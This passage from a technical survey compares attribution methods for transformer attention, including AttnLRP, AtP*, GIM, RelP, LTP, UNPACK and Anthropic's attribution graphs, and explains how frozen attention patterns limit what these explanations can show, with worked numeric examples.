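*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) builds on AttnLRP to explain image classifiers, but uses the CP-LRP rule for attention. Its scores are meant to add up to the prediction, and the paper describes CP-LRP as preserving this total.

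Nishankar and colleagues also give reasons to distrust the usual tests on images. Modern vision transformers often keep their prediction when part of the image is masked, and across 10 architectures and 14 methods, one common removal score, Faithfulness Correlation, was indistinguishable from noise. A good score for location is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because on datasets of large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of every image gets a near-perfect score for hitting the object.

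Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, instead checked relevance against biology. They used LRP to explain models that classify cells by gene activity, and the most relevant genes matched known markers of each cell type better than the most active genes did. This result supports LRP in general but doesn't favor any particular treatment of attention.

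### Why the studies disagree

Removal curves depend only on the order of the scores, so they can disagree with correlations, which also depend on their size. Suppose that removing four tokens one at a time lowers the output by 3, 2, 1 and 0. Scores of 30, 2, 1 and 0 have the right order, but their correlation with these effects is only 0.81. Scores of 2, 3, 1 and 0 rank the wrong token first, yet their correlation is nearly the same, at 0.80. A method that exaggerates one token's relevance can therefore do very well on removal curves but only moderately well on correlation.

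Order-based tests also have a weakness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents a method that spreads its scores over many words, and reports that it does worse on these tests because slight noise swaps words that are next to each other in the ranking. This reason comes from the method's developers, who have an interest in defending it, but it would apply to any explanation with many nearly equal scores.

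The result of a faithfulness test also depends on how a token is removed. In Llama 2, a token whose embedding is set to zero still takes part in attention. Its key and value in the first layer are zero, but a score of zero still gets a share of attention. Its query is also zero, so it attends equally to everything before it and carries that average into the next layer. Masking, as You and colleagues did it, gives the token's share of attention to the other tokens. In the two-token head, setting the first token's key and value to zero lowers the output by 1.262, while masking it lowers the output by 1.762. The tester therefore compares the same relevance scores with different numbers depending on the method.

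Finally, differences between the models affect the two methods unequally. AttnLRP gains most on models with gated or routing layers, where part of the improvement is unrelated to queries and keys. BERT attends to tokens in both directions, whereas GPT-2 and Llama attend only to the current and earlier tokens. But even within one model family, the choice of measure can reverse the result. On BERT, AttnLRP is better at finding the subject of a verb, while CP-LRP is better at matching leave-one-out on short sentences. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same models, use both ways of removing tokens, and change only the attention rules.

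### What token scores cannot test

All of these tests score input tokens, pixels or genes, so none of them checks the relevance that AttnLRP gives to a particular query or key.

In the two-token head, AttnLRP assigns the first token 0.440 through its value and 0.105 through its key. A method that assigned all 0.545 through the value would produce the same token score and get the same result on every test described here. In a deeper model, the two methods would send relevance to different features of the token in earlier layers, so their token scores might diverge, but a test on the input would measure only the combined effect of those differences.

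The tests are least informative about heads with very concentrated attention. In these heads, AttnLRP gives queries and keys almost no relevance, much like CP-LRP, and differs from CP-LRP mainly by halving the relevance of the values. If AttnLRP ranks the tokens better, the relevance it gives the query can't be the reason.

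## What do corrected gradients and interventions show about queries and keys?

Researchers can test the credit given to a query by replacing that query inside the model and measuring how the output changes. Five methods either estimate such effects with little computation or assign credit without estimating them. Of these, only AtP* comes with a comparison of its scores for individual queries and keys to the effects of replacing them.

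### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts. In an example from Kramár and colleagues, Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Jessica". In the reference prompt, Ashley gives the drink instead. The researcher runs the model on the reference prompt and stores, say, the query that one head computes at the last word. The researcher then runs the original prompt, puts the stored query in the same place, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual:

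effect(q) = L(original prompt with q replaced) − L(original prompt)

L is a number computed from the model's output, such as the logit of "Jessica". The head's keys and values stay the same, so the new query can affect L only through that head's attention weights.

Such an effect means that the output depended on whatever differs between the two queries. The reverse experiment puts the original query into a run on the reference prompt and tests whether that alone restores the answer. The two experiments can give different results. If a head attends to "Jessica" only when both its query and the key at "Jessica" are right, replacing either one breaks the answer, but restoring only the query does not bring it back.

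Patching a query shows no effect when the query is nearly the same on both prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch each head's output, which can still reveal that the head matters.

Later parts of the model can make up for a replaced query. Edin and colleagues list three known causes outside the head: backup heads that take over, feed-forward neurons that normally erase part of a head's output, and normalisation layers, which amplify the remaining contributions when one shrinks. If a new query lowers a head's contribution by 0.76 and a backup head restores 0.60, the measured effect is 0.16. This figure is correct for the effect of replacing the query, but it understates what the query contributed in the original run.

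The main obstacle is compute, because every replacement needs its own forward pass. A model with 1,024 heads computes more than a million queries on a 1,000-token prompt, so patching them all takes as many passes for a single pair of prompts.

### Attribution patching and AtP*

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a query q with the replacement q_ref, the estimate is

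estimated effect(q) = (q_ref − q) · ∂L/∂q

This treats the whole route from the query to the output as a straight line, which is a poor description of a saturated softmax. AtP* replaces that estimate for queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights exactly and use a straight line only for the rest of the model:

estimated effect(q) = Σ_j (A_j,new − A_j) · ∂L/∂A_j

The new weights come from combining the reference query with the original keys. In the two-token head, this correction gives the exact answer, because the output is linear in the attention weights.

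| Original query | Replacement | True change in output | Attribution patching | Softmax recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.300 | −0.210 | −0.300 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.523 | −0.840 | −1.523 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.000 | −0.0009 | −1.000 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.000 | 5.000 | 1.000 |

The last two rows swap the original and the reference. Attribution patching almost entirely misses the effect in one direction and gives an estimate five times too large in the other. In a full model, the corrected estimate can still be wrong if the later layers respond non-linearly to the head's new output.

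Keys take more work, because one key affects the attention of every later position. Recomputing every row for every key would take an amount of computation that grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one score leaves the proportions among the other weights unchanged. If key j changes its score by ΔS_j, its new weight is

A_j,new = σ(log[A_j / (1 − A_j)] + ΔS_j)

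where σ is the sigmoid function. All other weights in the row shrink or grow by one common factor. Writing g_j for ∂L/∂A_j, the effect through that row is

[(A_j,new − A_j) / (1 − A_j)] · (g_j − Σ_m A_m g_m)

The algorithm adds up these effects over all rows. It makes one pass over the table of scores, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt length, as it does for attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

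The second correction in AtP*, called GradDrop, deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate for the indirect route is 10% too large, the estimated total is only 0.01. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the pass that blocks the later layer, the component's estimate is 1.00, so the average no longer falls close to zero. The extra passes require more computation, and because GradDrop averages absolute values, the final score doesn't show whether the component helped or hurt the answer.

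Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched the query, key, value and output of each head at each token position, one at a time, ranked them by measured effect size, and compared this ranking with the estimated one. One prompt asked for the country of Barcelona, with a prompt about Beijing as the reference. On this pair, most of the improvement in Pythia-12B came from recomputing the softmax, and GradDrop added less. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt. They therefore recommend using only the softmax correction for attention components in that setting.

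This is direct evidence about single queries and keys, but only about their ranking. The comparison did not test whether the estimated effects were the right size. It also did not count unimportant components that received high scores, since the intended procedure is to patch the highest-ranked candidates afterwards and discard those with no effect. For components outside the top group, the researchers patch random subsets together to put a statistical limit on the largest effect they might have missed.

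### GIM and joint effects

Recomputing the softmax does not help when two tokens carry the same content, for example when the two-token head has an extra copy of its first token. Changing only one copy's key has little effect, and AtP* would correctly estimate that effect as small. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method from Edin and colleagues, is designed to estimate the joint effect of changing both copies' keys.

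GIM leaves the forward pass alone. In the backward pass, it computes the softmax derivative from flatter attention weights, which it gets by dividing every score by a temperature T:

A_j(T) = exp(S_j / T) / Σ_m exp(S_m / T),  with T = 2

Flatter weights give more influence to tokens with different content, so the gains and losses in the derivative no longer cancel. With a temperature of 2, the derivative is also taken at scores halfway between the actual scores and equal scores, where a saturated softmax is steeper. The table compares the two derivatives in the head without the copy. It puts the flatter weights into the ordinary formula for the softmax derivative. A full derivative of the formula above would also divide by T, which would halve the figures in the last column.

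| Query | Fall in output with the first key at zero | Gradient × input | Gradient × input, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.066 | 0.701 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.0009 | 0.133 |

With the copied token and a query of 2, the same calculation gives each copy 0.262. Their total of 0.525 is close to the joint effect of 0.540, while ordinary gradient × input gives them a total of 0.237. For very strong matches, however, a temperature of 2 restores only a small part of the missing credit.

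GIM also treats the standard deviation in normalisation as a constant and halves the gradient at each product. AttnLRP does both, so inside an attention head GIM amounts to AttnLRP with a softer derivative at the softmax.

To test the temperature, Edin and colleagues looked for groups of tokens with noticeable attention weights and nearly equal contributions to the output. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 such groups per input, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest attention scores in a group together changed the output by more than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately. The softened gradient matched this joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. The test is closely related to queries and keys, but it covers only cases selected because the researchers expected the ordinary gradient to fail there.

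They also used GIM to find circuits, the small sets of connections between components that produce a particular behaviour. The main score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures how well circuits of various sizes preserve the model's performance. GIM averaged 2.13 across the benchmark's tasks and models, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching of connections and 1.56 for its best variant with integrated gradients. On a second score, which ignores the signs of the attributions, GIM only matched the integrated-gradients variant.

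A method can score higher on this benchmark than actually patching single connections. With GPT-2 and sentences like the one about Jessica, patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24, but with Qwen-2.5 patching scored 1.21 and GIM 2.02. A circuit removes many connections at once, so a method that predicts their joint effect can do better than exact measurements of each connection's separate effect.

GIM ranked input tokens slightly better than AttnLRP. Edin and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, which is high if removing the most relevant tokens damages the prediction, and sufficiency, which is low if those tokens alone preserve it. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, GIM scored better on comprehensiveness in 17 and AttnLRP in 9, and the two tied to two decimals in 4. For sufficiency, the counts were 21, 5 and 4.

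Little of GIM's token-ranking performance comes from the temperature, though. The researchers removed one part of the method at a time, on five models and six datasets. These are the averages of their published results:

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Normalisation not held constant | 0.55 | 0.56 |
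| Gradients of products not halved | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The GIM paper does not repeat this comparison for circuits, so the benchmark result does not show how much the temperature contributed there. The paper also acknowledges that GIM assumes a change always affects all interacting scores together, so GIM overstates the effect of changing only one of two copies.

### RelP gives no credit through the softmax

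Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used LRP to improve attribution patching. LRP writes the relevance of an activation as the activation times a coefficient. Relevance patching, or RelP, uses that coefficient in place of the derivative:

estimated effect(n) = (n_ref − n) · ρ_n

Here n is the activation and ρ_n is its LRP coefficient. The backward pass halves the gradient at the gates of feed-forward layers and holds normalisation constant. It also holds the attention weights constant, following Ali and colleagues' rule for the softmax. Every query and key therefore has a coefficient of zero, so RelP predicts that replacing them has no effect.

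The gain is large for other components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica, in eight models. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The measured effects include a feed-forward layer's effects through later queries and keys, which RelP ignores. These ignored effects must have been small or roughly proportional to the rest, since the correlation stays the same if all estimates are too low by the same factor.

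The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers. Frozen attention may be one reason, because some heads that matter for this task act through the queries of later heads. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest studying gradients in attention more closely and choosing rules more carefully, but they did not test a version that passes credit through the softmax.

They also used RelP to find circuits of features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as circuits from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps per estimate. The features were in the layers' outputs and in the vectors passed between layers, so this test does not cover queries and keys either.

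### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), a method from Jantsch and colleagues, starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of the predicted token. It carries this target vector backwards to every layer. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the target at that point, so one backward pass scores all components without a reference prompt.

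At an attention head, the target splits into separate targets for the token vectors that supply the query, key and value. If g_i is the target arriving at the head's output for position i, the first two are, without rotary encoding and normalisation:

query target for token i = ¼ W_Q Σ_j δ_ij k_jᵀ / √d_k

key target for token j = ¼ W_K Σ_i δ_ij q_iᵀ / √d_k

δ_ij = A_ij (v_j − o_i) · g_i

The value path gets a weight of one half. In the two-token head, δ is 0.210 for the first token, so the query's target is 0.0525 and its score is 2 × 0.0525 = 0.105. The query's AttnLRP relevance is also 0.105, because LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax step and divides the credit in the same proportions. LTP therefore has the same weakness as AttnLRP when the softmax saturates.

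Unlike AttnLRP, LTP allows the split of credit to vary between content (the values and the corresponding path through feed-forward layers) and the queries, keys and feed-forward gates. Jantsch and colleagues tried different splits on a set of factual prompts. Giving content 50% to 70% of the credit worked best for ranking input tokens, while giving it about 20% worked best for ranking components. This suggests that queries, keys and gates matter more for finding components than for finding tokens. But the comparison varied attention and the gates together, so it does not isolate the effect of queries and keys.

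The researchers then kept only the top-ranked heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and set the others to zero, or zeroed the top-ranked ones and kept the rest. On the factual prompts, LTP had a combined score of 123.5 and attribution patching had 81.4. On the sentences about who receives a drink, LTP scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9.

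For 200 of those sentences, Jantsch and colleagues also patched each of the model's 1,024 heads and compared the effects with LTP's scores. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was close to random. Patching a whole head replaces the result of its query, keys and values together, so a method could divide the credit among the three badly and still do well on this test.

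### Fixed shares for query, key and value

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, avoid both gradients and interventions. Their method, UNPACK, rests on a form that attention and feed-forward layers share:

output = φ(S) U

S contains scores, φ turns them into weights, and U contains the values that those weights multiply. In an attention head, φ is the softmax and U contains the values carried from other tokens. In a feed-forward layer, φ is the activation function and each neuron's value is a fixed vector.

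UNPACK keeps the weights φ(S) fixed at their forward-pass values. It first divides a head's credit among the attended tokens in proportion to what each added to the output, then splits each token's share equally among the query, the key and the value. It passes each part to the earlier components that produced the query, key or value, in proportion to how much they contributed to the score or to the value. A limit on the denominators prevents very large credits when contributions nearly cancel.

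Queries and keys thus receive credit by a fixed convention even though the attention weights are constant. In the two-token head with a query of 10, the query receives 0.333, compared with 0.0002 under AttnLRP. But the convention also credits queries that have no effect on the output. If both keys are 1, the values are 3 and 1, and the query is 2, the head attends equally to both tokens and outputs 2. UNPACK gives the query a third of that, or 0.667, although the output would be 2 for any query.

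Chen and colleagues distinguish such contributions from causal effects, and they checked the method in several ways. In one check, they measured how strongly each component affects the scores of later heads. They used the spread of the component's contributions across the attended tokens, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the attention weights. They then subtracted the component's output from the input of all later attention layers and recorded how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.86 within a layer. The subtraction also changes the values in those layers, so the correlation does not measure the effect through queries and keys alone.

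A second check does separate them. Wang and colleagues (2023) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences in which one of two names occurs twice and the other name is the answer. Using path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another, they found that one group of heads suppresses the repeated name by changing the queries of later heads that copy a name to the output. When Chen and colleagues traced credit back through the queries of the copying heads, a suppressing head appeared in every case, with a median rank of 1. When they traced it through the keys, a suppressing head appeared in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. UNPACK also found the other two connections they tested, one through keys and one through values, in at least 95% of cases.

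These rankings leave out the first layer, whose components received high credit on almost any prompt. To separate them from components that matter for the task, Chen and colleagues used control sentences in which no name repeats. On these sentences, heads from the known circuit in the third to seventh layers appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. High credit on one prompt is therefore not enough to show that the answer depends on a component.

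On 300 ordinary sentences, UNPACK also ranked tokens slightly better than the alternatives in GPT-2 small. Its area between the removal curves was 0.085, compared with 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP. AttnLRP beat CP-LRP here even though frozen attention had done better at finding the subject of a verb in the same model.

### Which tests reach individual queries and keys

The methods differ most in what the researchers changed inside the model to check them.

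| Method | Credit for queries and keys | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| AtP* | From recomputed attention weights | Single queries and keys |
| GIM | From a softened derivative | Pairs of attention scores, sets of connections, input tokens |
| RelP | None | Outputs of layers, sets of features |
| LTP | From the ordinary derivative, a quarter of the weight each | Whole heads, neurons, input tokens |
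| UNPACK | A third each by convention | Inputs to later attention layers, input tokens |

GIM's test is the closest to the test of AtP*, but it removes pairs of attention scores instead of replacing a query or key. Replacing a query can change every score in its row, and replacing a key can change its token's score in every row that attends to it. UNPACK's comparison with the known circuit distinguishes queries from keys, but it tests whether the method finds the right earlier heads, not whether a query's credit matches the effect of replacing it.

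A direct comparison would use the same prompt pairs for all five methods and patch each query and key separately. The methods would also need to predict the same quantity. AtP* and RelP estimate the difference between two prompts, whereas LTP and UNPACK divide up the output of one. LTP could be adapted by multiplying its target by the difference between the two queries, but UNPACK has no equivalent derivative to multiply.

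## What goes unexplained when attention patterns are taken as given?

Attribution with frozen attention patterns doesn't explain why each head attended where it did. This hardly matters for some prompts, but for others the missing part is the whole explanation. The best-documented failures come from attribution graphs, which trace one output of a language model back through its internal features.

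### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic builds these graphs. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's feed-forward layers. It consists of features, which are artificial neurons that are active on few inputs and often have a readable meaning. The researchers keep the model's own attention layers, but they record the attention weights and normalisation divisors for the prompt under study and hold both constant. They also add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layers' output. The result reproduces the original model's logits exactly on that prompt.

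The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections ("error nodes") and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w adds up all the routes from what s writes to what t reads. The routes run through skip connections and the value paths of attention heads. A route through a single head, from token j to token i, adds this much to w:

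A_ij · (d_s W_V W_O e_t)

Here d_s is the vector that s writes, e_t is the vector that t uses to read its input, and W_O is this head's part of the layer's last weight matrix.

When A_ij is held constant, w does not depend on a_s, so doubling the activation doubles the edge. The edges into a feature then add up exactly to its input. If attention were allowed to vary, s might also change A_ij, and its effect would no longer be proportional to its activation. We would then need a convention for dividing the input among its sources, such as AttnLRP's equal split.

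This exactness applies to the substitute on one prompt, with its corrections included. Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the model itself on 50% of test prompts.

Freezing attention also affects which features a reader sees. A full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only about a tenth of the nodes, those with the most influence on the output. A feature that acts only through queries or keys has no path to the output in the graph, so pruning removes it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, observe that in the pruned graphs, tokens before the last one often keep only features from early layers. They think this suggests that the model fetches information early and does much of the remaining computation at the last token. But features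 from late layers at earlier tokens would also be missing if they mattered only as keys.

The quality scores for the graphs do not measure this loss. The completeness score measures what share of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. Error nodes cover only what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so a graph could get a perfect score and still omit everything that determined the attention pattern.

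### Where the graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues report that freezing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. In their simplest example, a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, continues with "Sally". The graph connects features for the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally", but it does not show that the model copied that word because "Aunt" came before it. Earlier work had already explained this behaviour, called induction, in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards.

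In this example a reader can guess the missing step. Guessing is harder when the model is asked in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from the token "B" and from a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Searching further, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They suspect that the features influence which option the model attends to, but they stress that much of this account is conjecture. The model might instead tag each letter and its answer with a shared label and use the label to find the letter. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that a feature marking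 the last token of the correct option cannot be the only mechanism. According to the post, models seem to use a similar mechanism even where such a feature could not work. With attention frozen, these accounts could all lead to the same edges from "B" to the answer, so the graph cannot be used to distinguish them.

A less obvious case is a prompt where the model has to complete the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph traces the answer, "DAG", to the other three words and shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing attention patterns, but they did not test this. Someone who saw only the graph could easily conclude that the model ignored the word.

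Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they note that their published examples come from these successes. Frozen attention patterns are only one possible cause of the failures. Error nodes can also hide a step, a feature may matter because something suppressed it, and some graphs are too complicated to understand. Neither paper reports how many failures were due to attention, so we can't tell how many resulted from freezing it. If the graphs reveal no problem in a model, Lindsey and colleagues regard that as only modest evidence that the model is safe.

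In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that adding features for the outputs of attention layers made the graphs moderately easier to interpret. These features show the layer and token at which attention acted, but many resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from it. They also do not explain how the attention patterns form, which Jermyn and colleagues call the core remaining problem.

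### Predicting what a change would do

People often use an explanation to predict what would happen if something in the model or the prompt were different. A frozen explanation answers a narrower question, namely what would happen if every head kept attending to the same tokens in the same proportions. For a single query, the prediction misses the true output by

true output − frozen prediction = Σ_j (A_j,new − A_j) · v_j,new

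The error is zero if the attention weights stay the same, or if all the new values are equal. The table applies this to the two-token head, with its query of 2, keys of 1 and 0, values of 1 and −1, and output of 0.762.

| Change | Predicted output, attention frozen | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| First value from 1 to 0 | −0.119 | −0.119 |
| Query from 2 to 0 | 0.762 | 0 |
| First key and first value both to 0 | −0.119 | −0.500 |
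| First value to 0.9, first key from 1 to 2 | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The last row could describe removing a feature that adds a little to the first token's value but also weakens its key. With the attention pattern frozen, the predicted output falls, but the actual output rises because the head now attends more strongly to the first token.

Making the change smaller does not correct the prediction. With a hundredth of the change in the last row, the frozen calculation predicts a fall of 0.0009, but the output rises by 0.0033. The calculation drops one of the two terms in the product rule, and both terms shrink at the same rate as the change gets smaller. Ameisen and colleagues compare their substitute to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away. That comparison works if attention is also frozen in the original model. If attention can move, the substitute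 matches the original on the exact prompt but can be wrong about whether the output rises or falls, even for a small change.

Their validation experiments cannot reveal such errors. The researchers suppress or amplify features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts, but they keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects are almost certain to match, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed attention weights. The experiments therefore really test the indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third. To find out whether a graph predicts the model's normal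 behaviour, researchers would have to repeat the interventions and let the softmax compute new weights.

An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, describes a case in which redirected attention decides the answer. In harmful contexts, a model answers multiple-choice questions incorrectly because features related to refusal act on the queries and stop the relevant heads from attending to the correct option. Steering against just one of these features restored accuracy on the dataset to 93%. An explanation that holds attention patterns fixed would not have predicted any recovery by this route, since it assumes that the heads still do not attend to the correct option.

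### Position

In models with rotary encoding, freezing attention also leaves the effect of position unexplained. The encoding rotates the queries and keys but not the values, so position affects a head's output only through the attention weights, which the explanation treats as fixed.

AttnLRP passes relevance back to the queries and keys but assigns all of it to the tokens. Bakish and colleagues extend it with position-aware LRP (PA-LRP), which treats each input as a token together with its position. Older models add a position vector to the token's vector at the input, and the ε-rule is enough to divide the relevance between the two. If the token contributes 3 and the position 1 to an entry with a relevance of 4, the token gets 3 and the position 1. A method that reports only the token's share loses a quarter of the relevance and so violates conservation.

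For rotary encoding, the rotation multiplies the query and the key, so Bakish and colleagues use AttnLRP's equal split for products. In each layer, the position of token i receives

R(position i) = ½ R(rotated query i) + ½ R(rotated key i)

Each layer has its own positional relevance. A token's final score is the sum of the positive entries of its own relevance and of its positional relevance in all layers. This step discards negative entries, so the final scores are no longer guaranteed to sum to the output.

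Bakish and colleagues compared AttnLRP, PA-LRP and a version that uses positional relevance alone. The table gives the model's output error in two kinds of removal test, which they call generation and pruning, and lower is better.

| Model and data | Test | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7b, IMDB | Generation | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Llama 2-7b, IMDB | Pruning | 6.55 | 6.82 | 6.33 |
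| Tiny-Llama, IMDB | Generation | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| Tiny-Llama, IMDB | Pruning | 4.03 | 3.95 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple choice | Generation | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple choice | Pruning | 68.9 | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3-8B, next word | Generation | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3-8B, next word | Pruning | 42.0 | 40.8 | 40.7 |

PA-LRP beats AttnLRP in seven of the eight rows. On a second measure, the area under the activation curve, it is always better, but only by 0.002 to 0.017. The pruning result for Tiny-Llama contradicts the paper's claim of an improvement on every measure for the models trained on film reviews. The paper also credits PA-LRP with reducing Tiny-Llama's generation error by 51%, but the position-only version achieved that reduction, and PA-LRP reduced the error by 39%.

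Giving relevance to position was not enough for a consistent improvement, since the gains also depended on how the method combines the layers. In a separate test on Llama 2-7b, Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects positive relevance layer by layer. The area under the activation curve in the generation test fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, and the pruning error rose to 7.16, also worse than AttnLRP's.

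They also tested the DeiT image classifiers. PA-LRP was clearly better at finding patches that could be removed without harm, but when the most relevant patches were removed first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. DeiT adds its position vectors at the input, so these results do not test the rule for rotary encoding.

Bakish and colleagues were surprised that positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP, and they see this as evidence that position carries much of the signal. In the Llama models, however, the rule computes positional relevance entirely from the relevance of queries and keys. It always gives position half of that relevance, even when a query and a key match on meaning and the rotation barely changes their score. The rule also credits each position separately, although positions affect the score only through the distance between them.

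The position-only result may therefore be better evidence about queries and keys than about position. Its token scores come from the query-key path alone, and they rank tokens roughly as well as AttnLRP's full scores. This indirectly supports the relevance AttnLRP gives to queries and keys. Ordinary token scores mix that relevance with the relevance of the values.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

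Researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output before attribution graphs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that the weights show how important each input is. Across various language tasks, the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. The two-token head illustrates the second finding, because if both values are 1, the output is 1 whatever the weights are.

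Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test must account for the rest of the model. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks with attention: comparing the learned weights with uniform ones, measuring how much the weights vary between training runs, using frozen weights from trained models in a simple diagnostic, and training an entire model to attend differently. Even where they found reliable alternative weights, those weights did poorly in the diagnostic. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless for explanation.

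*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes that the main studies in this debate aimed only to identify the input tokens most responsible for a prediction. Since input saliency methods exist for that purpose, it recommends them over attention weights.

This debate is about whether the weights explain the output. The failures of attribution graphs also raise the question of what explains the weights. In the Aunt Sally example, a large weight on the earlier "Sally" could account for the output, but it would not explain why that weight was large. When both values are 1, the weights of 0.881 and 0.119 still result from the query and the keys, but knowing how would not help to explain the output. The origin of an attention pattern matters most when a different pattern would have changed the answer, as in the multiple-choice questions. For such cases, Ameisen and colleagues suggest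 attributing attention scores to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. A second article on the Transformer Circuits Thread adds that the graphs lose information by summing over heads, so an explanation of the scores has to identify which heads were responsible.

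## Can an attention score be explained as a sum of feature pairs?

An attention score exactly equals a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that supplies the query and one at the token that supplies the key. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) used this decomposition, called QK attribution, to add the missing query-key path to Anthropic's attribution graphs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the features the method identified changed the model's answers. But each sum explains only one score, and a head's attention depends on how all of its scores compare.

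### From token vectors to feature pairs

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates a token's vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Kamath and colleagues train one for each layer of the model. For the token with the query, the result is

x_i = Σ_a f_a u_a + b + e_i

Here f_a is the activation of feature a at this token and u_a is the feature's direction. The bias b is the same for every token, and the error e_i is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The token with the key has its own activations g_c and its own error e_j:

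x_j = Σ_c g_c u_c + b + e_j

The attention score is x_i W x_jᵀ / √d_k, where W is the combined matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ. It is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two token vectors when the other stays the same. We can therefore multiply it out like a pair of brackets:

S_ij = [Σ_a Σ_c f_a g_c (u_a W u_cᵀ) + Σ_a f_a (u_a W bᵀ) + Σ_c g_c (b W u_cᵀ) + b W bᵀ + error terms] / √d_k

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same four kinds of term but leaves out those with errors. Including features, bias and error on both sides gives nine kinds, five of which contain an error. The term for a pair of features is the product of their two activations and a strength, u_a W u_cᵀ / √d_k, which depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary.

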